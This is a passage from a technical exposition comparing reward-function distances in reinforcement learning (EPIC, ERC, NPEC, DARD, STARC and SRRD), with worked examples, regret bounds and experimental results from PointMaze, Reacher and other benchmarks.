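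The proof starts by dividing each canonical reward by its root-mean-square size. EPIC is half the root-mean-square difference between the resulting normalised rewards, so their average absolute difference is at most 2D_EPIC. No transition is more than K times as likely under a policy as under the coverage distribution. Swapping one normalised reward for the other therefore changes a policy's expected reward by at most 2K·D_EPIC per step, and its return by at most 2K·D_EPIC/(1 − γ). Regret compares two policies, which doubles this bound. Converting back to the original units multiplies it by the size of the canonical reward, which is at most 4‖R‖₂ because the canonical reward has four terms, none larger than ‖R‖₂. The constant in the final bound is therefore 2 × 2 × 4 = 16.

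For the swapped reward, the bound is about 465, which guarantees nothing because no policy in the three-state world can lose more than 10. To guarantee a regret below 1, the distance would have to be about 0.001. The bound does show that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does under any dynamics, which a policy's score in one environment can't show.

The guarantee also requires K to be finite, and it's useful only if K is moderate. The coverage distribution must therefore include the transitions that both best policies make in the environment where someone will use the reward. With coverage from the nearly perfect expert, K has to exceed 10¹⁷ to allow for an agent that stays in C. Finding the best policy for R̂ requires training, which EPIC is supposed to avoid. Without training, the user has to guess where that policy might go and choose coverage broad enough to include it. Including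 transitions that never occur loosens the bound, because K has to be larger for the rest.

For continuous states and actions, Gleave and colleagues assume that rewards change smoothly, and they replace K with a measure of how far the policies' transitions lie from those in the coverage distribution. The proof for finite environments assumes that the states and actions in the coverage distribution are drawn independently, like those in the canonical reward, but successive states in a real trajectory aren't independent. Gleave and colleagues allow the two distributions to differ, but Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that some of the theoretical results then no longer hold. They also prove that EPIC doesn't bound regret as a share of the return at stake.

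A large distance doesn't imply a large regret either. If every action leads to a random state, all policies earn the same return, so the regret is zero for any pair of rewards. Gleave and colleagues conclude that no distance between rewards can give a lower bound on regret in every environment.

### Two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues had no standard distance to compare EPIC with, so they built two others. One of them, Episode Return Correlation (ERC), computes the return of each trajectory in a sample under both rewards and takes the Pearson distance between the two lists of returns. ERC quantifies a comparison that earlier researchers had made by eye, using scatter plots of returns.

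Like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in the previous section, ERC can change under shaping when trajectories start in different states. Suppose an agent in the three-state world starts in A or B equally often, moves to one of the three states and stays there. The true returns are 10, 5 and 0. Shaping with a potential of 20 in B lowers all returns from B by 20 and changes no behaviour, but it gives an ERC distance of 0.56, compared with only 0.5 for the swapped reward. With a large enough potential, the start state dominates the returns, and ERC can make rewards that differ only by shaping look like opposites, or very different rewards look the same.

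The other distance, Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC), searches all shaped and rescaled versions of one reward for the version closest to the other. It then divides the distance between them by the distance the same search would find starting from the zero reward. The search varies only one reward, because shrinking both towards zero would make any two rewards arbitrarily close.

As a result, NPEC distance depends on the order of the two rewards, so it is not a pseudometric. Gleave and colleagues give an example with two states, neither of which the agent can leave, no discounting, and distance measured by the average absolute difference. One reward is 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the other is 1 in both. Halving the first reward makes it match the constant reward in one state and differ by 1 in the other, which gives an NPEC distance of 0.5. When the constant reward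 is rescaled to match the first instead, no scale does better than the zero reward, so the distance is 1.

In all but small environments, NPEC also has to train a neural network to represent the potential, and its search often fails to find the best potential. Gleave and colleagues tested this on an agent that moves along a line towards a target. They compared a reward given only at the target with an equivalent one that adds shaping for getting closer. EPIC put the distance between the two below 0.001, while NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC gave 0.56. Computing NPEC for all the pairs of rewards took 31 hours. In harder tasks, NPEC often exceeded its theoretical maximum of 1.

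ERC had one advantage over EPIC. On a simulated one-legged robot, EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 for any pair of a running reward and a backflipping reward, while ERC gave lower distances when both rewarded movement in the same direction. This worked because the rewards for that robot had similar shaping, which ERC's user would normally have to know in advance.

### Path and Cliff

Path and Cliff, the two grid rewards from the previous section, have the same best policy unless the agent can slip. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, even with transitions from the grid without slipping. EPIC can detect the difference there because its coverage includes steps off the cliff, which neither reward's best policy takes.

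Two other rewards for the grid, Sparse and Dense, look quite different but differ only by shaping and scale, so the EPIC distance between them is 0. The distance of 0.27 between Path and Cliff is fairly small, slightly more than the 0.26 above for a reward that was merely indifferent between B and C. It shows that the two aren't equivalent, but someone still has to work out in which environments the difference matters.

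### The PointMaze experiment

The largest test used PointMaze, the wall-and-goal task from the previous section. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards: one by regression on labels of the true reward, one from comparisons between short pieces of trajectory, and two with AIRL, one state-only and one unrestricted.

They measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions: a policy that acts at random, an expert policy, and a mixture that switches between the two. They then trained new policies on each finished reward with nine random seeds, both in the original maze and in a test maze with the wall moved. A policy from the original maze runs straight into the moved wall. The returns below are averages under the true reward, and values closer to zero are better:

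| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, unrestricted | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

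AIRL's own policies had shown no problem in the original maze. EPIC measured a large distance between each of AIRL's two rewards and the true reward without training a policy, and the new policies failed badly. The unrestricted reward's distance of 0.93 on the expert's transitions corresponds to a correlation of −0.73, so it tended to be low where the true reward was high.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that AIRL's rewards are reasonable on the transitions its own policy makes but not on those an untrained policy makes. This fits the later finding by McKinney and colleagues that training the original policy for longer made new policies worse. But the effect didn't clearly appear in their small tabular world, so it may depend on the task.

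The methods weren't tested on entirely equal terms. AIRL learned from an expert's demonstrations, whereas the regression and comparison methods learned from labels given by the true reward, on transitions of the kind that EPIC later tested. In AIRL's favour, Gleave and colleagues ran it five times and kept the run with the highest return. They were testing distances, not learning methods, and a mixture of good and bad rewards is useful for that.

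EPIC's ranking of the four rewards was the same under all three coverage distributions, and each reward's distance varied by less than a factor of two. NPEC and ERC were much less stable. With random coverage, the NPEC distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the state-only AIRL reward as for the comparison reward, but with expert coverage it was only twice as large. The same ratio for ERC fell from 22 to about 1.5.

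Four deliberately bad coverage distributions had more effect on EPIC. One confined a random policy to a tiny square that didn't include the goal. With this distribution, the regression reward had a distance of 0.705, almost the same as the state-only AIRL reward at 0.713. Another used a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal, which reversed the order of the two AIRL rewards. The other two sampled states independently, and so included impossible jumps, but left the order unchanged.

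EPIC clearly separated the two good rewards from the two bad ones in both mazes, but it was less successful at ranking the two good ones. The comparison reward was further from the true reward than the regression reward was under every coverage distribution in the table, yet policies trained on it did better in the test maze. They also did better than policies trained on the true reward, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. A policy's return depends partly on how easy the reward is to learn from. EPIC ignores this by design, so shaping can make learning much easier or harder without changing the EPIC distance.

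### The Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues designed a fifth reward, Mirage, to defeat all three distances. It is the reward from the previous section that is correct except near one spot, which lies on the far side of the wall and acts as a false goal. Its EPIC distances were:

| Coverage | Mirage | Regression, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| random policy | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| expert policy | 0.00005 | 0.034 |
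| mixture | 0.397 | 0.026 |

With random or expert coverage, Mirage looks better than the regression reward, although policies trained on Mirage did far worse. The random policy seldom gets past the wall, and the expert goes straight to the true goal, so neither reaches the false goal often. The mixture does, because the expert's actions take it around the wall and the random actions then move it off the expert's route. With the mixture, Mirage is about as far from the true reward as the state-only AIRL reward is.

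The mixture worked because its trajectories happened to reach the right place. In a larger environment, a false goal could be somewhere that neither policy, nor a mixture of the two, would reach. Gleave and colleagues say that any method that tests a reward from the outside, including training a policy, can only check the transitions it tries. One remedy is to train a policy on the learned reward and add its transitions to the coverage distribution, since optimisation leads the policy to places where that reward is too high. This also meets the condition on K for the policy most likely to violate it, but it requires the training that EPIC was meant to avoid.

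Researchers still often use EPIC with narrow coverage. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* takes the states for its humanoid tasks from a trained expert. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) computes the EPIC distance within each trajectory and averages the results. Adding a constant to every reward in a trajectory doesn't change the correlation within that trajectory, so a model can score perfectly this way and still be wrong about which of two trajectories is better.

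### Distance from a reference reward and success at the task

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) provides the least favourable evidence. In iterative reward design, a language model writes a reward function as code, an algorithm trains a policy on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. The study measured how far each round's best reward was from the task's reference reward, which the language model never saw. It tested four methods, each with five rounds and ten seeds, on ten robot-arm tasks and four simulated movement tasks.

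The rewards were much closer to the reference than random rewards were. On the arm tasks, their average distance was about 0.2 for three methods and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On the movement tasks, it was between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74. But the distance had almost no relation to how well the resulting policies performed. Its rank correlation with the benchmark score was −0.08 on the arm tasks and +0.08 on the movement tasks, although it reached −0.4 or +0.4 on individual tasks.

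Coverage probably explains part of this. The study took its 1,024 transitions per comparison from competent policies, which were scripted experts for the arm tasks and policies trained on the reference reward for the rest. This coverage is similar to the expert coverage that missed Mirage. A reward that agrees with the reference along a successful path but misleads a policy early in training would have a small distance but produce a poor policy. Recomputing the distances with a mixture of competent and random behaviour would show how common such rewards were.

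Poor coverage doesn't readily explain the opposite case, where a reward far from the reference produces a good policy. On the arm tasks, the distance rose significantly between the first round and the last in 10 of the 40 combinations of method and task, and fell significantly in only 1. The policies improved over the same rounds, so the search found good rewards without getting closer to the reference. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) gives a clearer case from a racing game, where a reward written by a language model produced a better driver than GT Sophy, the agent whose reward served as the reference.

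Several rewards can be good because succeeding at a task requires much less than agreeing with the reference reward. An arm-task policy gets the full score for an episode if it succeeds at any moment, but the reference reward gives points at every step for reaching, grasping and placing. In the three-state world, the reward of −1,000 for B and 0.99 for C is as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward is, yet its best policy is perfect as long as A is available.

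Two features of the study would have weakened the correlation in any case. Almost all the rewards were fairly good, and EPIC also had trouble ranking the good rewards in PointMaze. The researchers also limited policy training so that differences between rewards would show. The scores therefore depended on how quickly an agent could learn from each reward, and shaping accounts for much of that speed.

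Other recent results are more favourable to comparing rewards directly. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning brought vision-language reward models closer to the true reward by EPIC distance, and that policies learned faster from the fine-tuned models. *RoboReward* (2026) used average error on new trajectories instead of EPIC distance, and found a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of robots trained with it. The models in these studies were meant to reproduce a given reward, so a departure from it was normally a mistake, whereas in reward design it may just be another way of specifying the task.

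IRL also aims to reproduce a particular reward, but a good benchmark score in the expert's own environment can make a large EPIC distance seem mistaken. This would happen with the swapped reward while A is there. The reward-design study trained and scored its policies in the same environments, so it didn't test whether EPIC predicts what happens when the environment changes. The PointMaze experiment tested this by moving the wall, but it covered only four learned rewards and Mirage.

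## Later reward distances: DARD, STARC and SRRD

EPIC removes shaping by averaging each reward over random pairs of states, including pairs the agent cannot move between in a single step. A reward written as a formula has a definite value for every pair, but a learned reward is usually a neural network trained only on real steps, so its output for an impossible step can be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contains nothing like this, but the network's reward for it still goes into EPIC's averages.

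### DARD: averaging over nearby steps

Wulfe and colleagues replaced the random states with states that the agent could actually reach next. Their distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses the canonical form

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γE[R(s',A,S'')] − E[R(s,A,S')] − γE[R(S',A,S'')].

Here A is a random action, S' is a state that could follow s, and S'' is a state that could follow s'. As in EPIC, the second step computes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards.

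Shaping still cancels. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward changes the four terms by

- γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
- γ²E[Φ(S'')] − γΦ(s')
- Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S')]
- γE[Φ(S')] − γ²E[Φ(S'')]

and these add up to 0.

In the three-state world, every state leads to all three, so DARD averages over the same states as EPIC and the swapped reward again has a distance of 0.5. The two methods differ when most jumps are impossible. For example, an agent on a long numbered line might only be able to move one place left or right at a time. For the move from 5 to 6, S' is 4 or 6 and S'' is 5 or 7. Three of the four combinations in the last term are real steps, but the fourth is a jump from 4 to 7. So DARD still includes some impossible steps, but they are much closer to real ones than a jump from 4 to 400, which EPIC's averages would include.

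DARD relies on the dynamics staying roughly the same after the distance is measured, so Wulfe and colleagues intended it for physical settings where the dynamics are unlikely to change.

### Tests on moving balls and a robot arm

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting a set of randomly moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. They measured the distance of several rewards from the true one, then trained a policy on each reward and recorded its true return. The distances below use transitions from a policy that acts at random:

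| Reward | DARD, Balls | EPIC, Balls | Return, Balls | DARD, Reacher | EPIC, Reacher | Return, Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible steps | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Network trained by regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Network trained on comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

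In Bouncing Balls, policies trained on the regression network do as well as those trained on the shaped reward it approximates, but the network's EPIC distance from the true reward is almost as large as an unrelated reward's. In Reacher, the comparison network has a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than the regression network does, but policies trained on the comparison network earned less than half as much reward as those trained on the regression network.

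Wulfe and colleagues confirmed the cause by training a second regression network on random pairings of states, so that its training data included EPIC's impossible steps. This network's EPIC distance was only 0.014 in Bouncing Balls and 0.027 in Reacher.

DARD ranks the two ordinary networks correctly in both environments, but its distances are a poor measure of how much worse the comparison network is. In Reacher, the distances are close, at 0.050 and 0.064, while the returns are 82 and 33.

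The tests also favoured DARD in some ways. In Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the networks inputs that are unreliable on impossible jumps, such as the squared distance between successive positions. In Reacher, they lengthened the time step and added a bonus for reaching the goal, because DARD works poorly when neighbouring steps have almost the same reward. Its formula subtracts the average reward of nearby steps, so when those rewards are nearly equal, most of what remains is the network's noise.

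The PointMaze task from the previous section has this problem. There, a regression network had a DARD distance of 0.195 with random coverage and 0.480 with expert coverage. The corresponding EPIC distances were 0.015 and 0.034. Making the time steps five times as long reduced the DARD distances to 0.016 and 0.048. Short time steps and smooth rewards are common in robotics, so this is a serious limitation.

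DARD also needs a model of the dynamics. In most cases, a learned model gave nearly the same distances as the original one. The main exception was Reacher with expert coverage, where errors in the learned model lowered the regression network's distance from 0.184 to 0.143, making the network look better than it was.

### Objections to DARD

Skalse and colleagues object to how DARD removes shaping. The last term of its formula depends on s and s' jointly, but a potential is a function of a single state. The canonical reward therefore isn't always a shaped version of the original, and it may rank policies differently. Applying the formula twice can also give a different result from applying it once. Wulfe and colleagues didn't prove a bound on regret, so regret might be large even when the DARD distance is small.

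Skalse and colleagues also give a counterexample. Three states form a ring, and both actions move the agent to the next state. Two rewards are 0 on every possible step. On impossible steps, one reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other is the reverse. The agent can never encounter the difference, but if every combination of state, action and next state counts equally, the DARD distance is 0.998.

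This counterexample is a little unfair because it needs a coverage distribution that includes impossible steps, whereas Wulfe and colleagues took theirs from real trajectories. With only real steps, both canonical rewards in the ring are zero and DARD is undefined. But the objection still applies to the agent on the line, where the reward for jumping from 4 to 7 affects the canonical reward of a real move.

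### Building a STARC distance

Skalse and colleagues instead propose STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances. A STARC distance removes the three kinds of change to a reward that preserve the policy ordering in a given environment (potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling) and measures the difference that remains.

The first step is canonicalisation. A canonicalisation function c must be linear, and it may change a reward only by shaping and S'-redistribution. It must also give two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only in those ways. EPIC's formula doesn't qualify because it doesn't remove differences due to S'-redistribution.

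The second step divides the canonical reward c(R) by its size, giving s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R)), where n is any norm. If c(R) is zero everywhere, so is s(R). The third step measures the distance between s(R₁) and s(R₂), using a norm or any metric bounded above and below by constant multiples of a norm.

The simplest canonicalisation is value-adjusted levelling (VAL):

c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')].

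The expectation is over the real next states S', and π can be any fixed policy. Averaging over S' removes S'-redistribution. For example, the second section's unreliable action has an average reward of 0.95 however the reward is split between its two outcomes. The value terms remove shaping, because a potential Φ lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s).

In the three-state world, a policy that chooses uniformly among the three moves earns an average of 0.5 per move under the true reward, so its value is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 in every state. The canonical reward for going to A is 1 − 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 0.5, and the canonical rewards for going to B and C are 0 and −0.5. The swapped reward has the same average, so its canonical rewards for A, B and C are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.

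We can check that shaping disappears by adding a potential of 1 in B to the true reward. The policy's value in B falls to 4, and the move from A to B now earns 1.4. The move's canonical reward is still 1.4 − 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 0.

Both canonical rewards have one entry for each of the nine moves and an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of √1.5, or 1.22. Dividing by this norm gives entries of 0.41, 0 and −0.41 for the true reward and 0.41, −0.41 and 0 for the swapped one. They differ by 0.41 on six moves, so the L2 distance between them is √(6 × 0.41²) = 1. The largest possible distance is 2, so halving the distance gives a scale from 0 to 1, on which the swapped reward is at 0.5, as it is under EPIC.

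EPIC and STARC agree only in simple worlds like this one. In the random world from the second section, where every action leads to a random state, VAL turns every state reward into zero, so all state rewards are at distance 0 from each other. This is correct there because all policies earn the same. STARC distances can reflect this because they are defined separately for each environment, but for the same reason a distance of 0 guarantees nothing once the dynamics change.

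### Soundness and completeness

Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two rewards R₁ and R₂. Suppose someone replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high. If R₁ is the true reward, this loses J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). Skalse and colleagues call a distance d *sound* if some constant U guarantees, for all such rewards and policies, that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁,R₂).

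The difference max J₁ − min J₁ is the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy can get. Soundness means that a small distance rules out a large loss, measured as a fraction of this gap.

A distance is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, at least one such replacement loses L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁,R₂) or more. A large distance then implies that a large loss is possible. (Two rewards that each make all policies equally good must also be at distance 0.)

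In the three-state world, the true returns range from 0 for always going to C to 10 for always going to A. The worst replacement under the swapped reward starts with a policy that goes to A half the time and to B half the time. Always going to C has the same return of 5 under the swapped reward, so that reward allows the change. The true return then falls from 7.5 to 0, which is 0.75 of the range. The same calculation for other rewards gives:

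| Reward for entering A, B and C | Half the L2 distance from the true reward | Largest possible loss, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1, −1,000, 0.99 | 0.71 | almost 1 |
| −1, −0.5, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Each loss is between one and two times the distance, so for this true reward U = 2 and L = 1 are enough.

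The reward with −1,000 for B shows how strict the standard is. Its best policy is perfect while A is available. But it ranks always going to C above going to A on all but one move in 100,000 and to B on that one, and switching from the second policy to the first would lose nearly all the true reward. EPIC's regret bound compares only the best policies for the two rewards, while soundness covers any two policies, including those an algorithm finds when it stops training early. Skalse and colleagues call this a fairly strong definition of regret and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

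They prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete. The soundness proof is much like the proof of EPIC's bound, except that the size of the canonical reward is at most a constant times the range of returns.

The proof of completeness uses the set of occupancy measures, where each reward is a direction in which returns increase. If two rewards point in different directions, there are two policies with equal returns under R₂ but different returns under R₁. This difference in returns grows with the angle between the rewards.

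### Why EPIC has a regret bound but isn't sound

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment. This is consistent with the bound in the previous section, which they also extend from optimal policies to all pairs of policies. That bound is proportional to ‖R‖₂, the size of the reward, whereas soundness requires a bound proportional to the range of returns. A reward can be very large and still leave the agent little to gain or lose, if most of it is for things the agent can't influence.

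In the three-state world, the true reward and its exact reverse are at an EPIC distance of 1. Suppose we add 100 to both for a step that never happens, choosing "go to A" in A and landing in B. No policy's return changes, so the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders. But if all 27 combinations of state, action and next state count equally, the EPIC distance falls to 0.02. An agent that optimises the reversed reward still goes to C forever and loses 10, the largest possible loss.

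EPIC's bound holds in this example because the extra 100 also raises ‖R‖₂, from 0.65 to 19. If the 100 were 10,000, the distance would be about a hundred times smaller and the norm about a hundred times larger, so the bound would hardly change. Judging by the distance alone, a reader would think the two rewards were almost the same. Half the L2 distance after VAL stays at 1 throughout, because impossible steps don't affect VAL.

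EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose the only reward in an environment is for one action in one state, and that action has two possible outcomes. One reward function gives 1 for the first outcome and 0.01 for the second, and another gives 0.01 and 1. Under either function, an agent does better the more often it takes that action. The two functions therefore rank all policies the same way whatever the dynamics, but their EPIC distance is above 0.

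### What uniqueness leaves open

If two distances d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete for the same environment, there are positive constants ℓ and u such that

ℓ · d₁(R₁,R₂) ≤ d₂(R₁,R₂) ≤ u · d₁(R₁,R₂)

for every pair of rewards. Skalse and colleagues conclude that STARC distances are essentially unique and that nobody should expect to improve on them substantially.

The result settles which rewards are at distance 0, and if one of the distances shrinks towards 0, so does the other. But it doesn't give the size of the constants, and two STARC distances can still rank two rewards differently by how close they are to the true reward. For example, the angle between two canonical rewards is also a STARC distance, if it is set to 90 degrees whenever exactly one of them is zero. Suppose one reward is zero everywhere and another gives 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.9 for C. The zero reward is closer to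 the true reward by half the L2 distance (0.5 against 0.67), but further away by the angle (90 degrees against 85).

### The test on random environments

To see which versions work best in practice, Skalse and colleagues compared 223 ways of measuring the difference between rewards. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and drew pairs of random rewards in each. Two independent random rewards are almost always unrelated, so they blended one reward into the other in 16 steps, which gave 49,152 pairs ranging from nearly identical to very different. For each pair, they computed how much an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward, as a share of the range of returns, and averaged the losses in the two directions.

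| Canonicalisation | Correlation with regret, L2 norms | Correlation with regret, best combination of norms |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 |
| VAL without the averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 |

With L2 norms, STARC had a clear lead, and using L1 norms (sums of absolute values) raised its correlation to 0.873. VAL also did better than EPIC's canonical form in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. But the best score overall came from a version of VAL that removes only shaping and so isn't a STARC distance. Like the best versions of EPIC and DARD, it uses a norm that weights each transition by its probability. Such a norm ignores impossible transitions and, as Skalse and colleagues suggest, may have much the same effect as removing S'-redistribution.

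The choice of norms also matters within the STARC family. With normalisation, the correlations for VAL range from 0.71 to 0.87, even though these distances are all equivalent up to constant factors. Without normalisation, none of the correlations for VAL exceeds 0.17.

The random rewards had independent values for every combination of state, action and next state. On average, an action could lead to only about 5 of the 32 states, so most of each reward's values were for transitions that could not occur. This put EPIC, which counts those transitions, at a disadvantage, because the experiment scored every distance under fixed dynamics. The experiment supports STARC for predicting regret in a known environment, but it didn't test how EPIC compares when the environment changes. It also measured regret only for optimal policies, which is a less demanding test than the worst case in the theorems.

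### Estimating STARC by sampling

In large environments, someone has to estimate a STARC distance from samples. VAL needs the values of a fixed policy, which a neural network can learn, but it doesn't need a search for a better policy. Skalse and colleagues tried this on Reacher, using the L2 distance on its full scale from 0 to 2:

| Compared with the true reward | Exact distance | Estimated distance |
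|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.897 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | unknown | 1.257 |
| Random reward | about 1.41 if unrelated | 1.378 |
| Reversed reward | 2 | 1.706 |

The estimates rank the rewards correctly, but their values are far off. A reward equivalent to the true one is estimated to be nearly halfway between the true reward and its opposite. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise, which always adds to a sum of absolute differences. That can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for the reversed reward is too low. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards weaken any correlation between them, positive or negative, and so pull every estimate towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards.

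An estimate like this can rank candidate rewards, but it can't show that any of them is good enough. A learned reward with an estimated distance of 0.9 might be equivalent to the true reward or seriously wrong. The theorems don't help here because they assume finitely many states and actions.

### SRRD: comparing rewards from few transitions

EPIC, DARD and STARC all assume that the reward is available for any transition their formulas require, but sometimes there is only a fixed set of recorded transitions with their rewards. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) consider a ten-by-ten grid. It has 10,000 pairs of starting and next states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions, however long anyone records it.

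Missing transitions distort EPIC's averages. The usual estimate adds up the available rewards but divides by the number there would be if no transitions were missing, so each missing transition counts as a reward of 0 and the shaping no longer cancels. Nyanhongo and colleagues demonstrated this with eight states and a constant reward, to which they added random shaping 1,000 times. Each transition's canonical reward should have stayed the same throughout. It did when all transitions were present, but its standard deviation rose to 2.84 with a third of them missing and to 7.36 with about three quarters missing.

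Their alternative is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which takes its averages over transitions that are likely to be in the recordings. Its canonical form is

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S₁) − R(s,A,S₂) − γR(S₃,A,S₄) + γ²R(S₁,A,S₅) − γR(S₂,A,S₆) + γR(S₃,A,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,A,S₅)].

| Set | States in it |
|---|---|
| S₁ | those that follow s' |
| S₂ | those that follow s, except terminal states |
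| S₃ | all states where a recorded transition starts |
| S₄ | all states where a recorded transition ends |
| S₅ | those that follow S₁ |
| S₆ | those that follow S₂ |

The first four terms combine DARD's nearby states with an average over the whole recording, like EPIC's. On their own, they leave some shaping behind:

γ²Φ(S₁) − γ²Φ(S₄) + γΦ(S₃) − γΦ(S₂), on average.

Each of the other four terms cancels one part of this, and the potentials they introduce cancel each other. Most of the averages are over transitions that run in the direction of real movement, so the recordings should contain them. The exceptions are the averages from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅, but even these should include some recorded transitions, because S₃ contains S₂ and S₄ contains S₁. If no transitions are missing and every state leads to every other, SRRD, DARD and EPIC are identical.

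Nyanhongo and colleagues also give a theorem that favours SRRD. Let M be the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward. They show that the leftover shaping, relative to the possible size of the canonical reward, is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their worst-case limit on the leftover shaping itself is 2M for all three methods. The ranking comes entirely from dividing by the possible size of the canonical reward, which is larger for SRRD because its formula has more terms. They acknowledge that the theorem may not predict the order in practice.

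SRRD also has a proven regret bound of the same form as EPIC's, but with a constant of 32 instead of 16. Because the bound is proportional to ‖R‖₂, it doesn't limit regret as a share of the range of returns.

### Experiments with SRRD

The experiments are better evidence for SRRD. Nyanhongo and colleagues took a reward and a heavily shaped version of it in a 20-by-20 grid, recorded separate random trajectories for each, and measured the distance between the two samples, which should be 0. SRRD came close to 0 with far fewer transitions than DARD or EPIC needed. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the recordings covered less than a tenth of all combinations, and EPIC did hardly better than a Pearson distance with no canonicalisation. A version of Bouncing Balls gave similar results.

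Dividing by the number of transitions found rather than the expected number improved the estimates when data were scarce. SRRD still performed best, so the usual estimate's treatment of missing transitions doesn't fully explain SRRD's advantage.

However, every pair in this experiment was equivalent, so a useless method that always returned 0 would have won. A second experiment required the distances to separate different rewards as well. Nyanhongo and colleagues created agents with different behaviour in seven domains, including StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records. They obtained several rewards for each agent, either written by hand or inferred by IRL. A classifier then had to say which agent a reward belonged to by looking at the nearest rewards whose agents it knew. These are the average accuracies over the seven domains, in per cent:

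| Source of the rewards | Plain Pearson | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 63.9 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 70.9 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 63.9 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| AIRL | 71.3 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| Preferential-Trajectory IRL | 69.9 | 73.1 | 72.8 | 76.0 |

SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of domain and source, and better than DARD in 24. Its lead was largest for hand-written rewards, some of which had deliberately added shaping, and was about 3 percentage points for rewards from IRL. The classifier only has to recognise that two rewards came from the same agent, which it could do even if IRL had made the same mistake in both. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that either reward is what the agent was pursuing.

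SRRD's advantage disappears when the rewards differ by more than shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues added random noise of up to five times the largest reward, and all the methods then gave about the same distances as plain Pearson. Noise on that scale changes which policies are best, so a large distance is correct, although they describe the result as a failure.

Both experiments left out STARC because VAL needs a policy's values for each reward, and computing those can take about as much work as finding a good policy. The results therefore don't show whether SRRD is better than STARC on sparse data. VAL is practical for someone with a simulator that can generate as many transitions as it needs. Someone with only a fixed set of recordings would have to estimate the policy's values from the same incomplete data that cause trouble for EPIC.

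## Carrying a recovered reward to a new environment

Suppose an agent can either gamble or play safe. The gamble leads to state u or state v with equal probability, and the safe action gives a reward of 0.4. One reward function gives 1 for reaching u and 0 for reaching v, and another does the reverse. The gamble has an expected reward of 0.5 under both, so an optimal expert gambles under either. A noisy expert's mistakes don't distinguish the two reward functions either. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational expert gambles 52.5 per cent of the time under both.

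Then the environment changes so that the gamble always leads to v. An expert that gets its reward at u now takes the safe option and collects 0.4. An agent that recovered the other reward keeps gambling and earns nothing under the expert's reward, although it matched the expert's behaviour perfectly before the change.

### Changed dynamics

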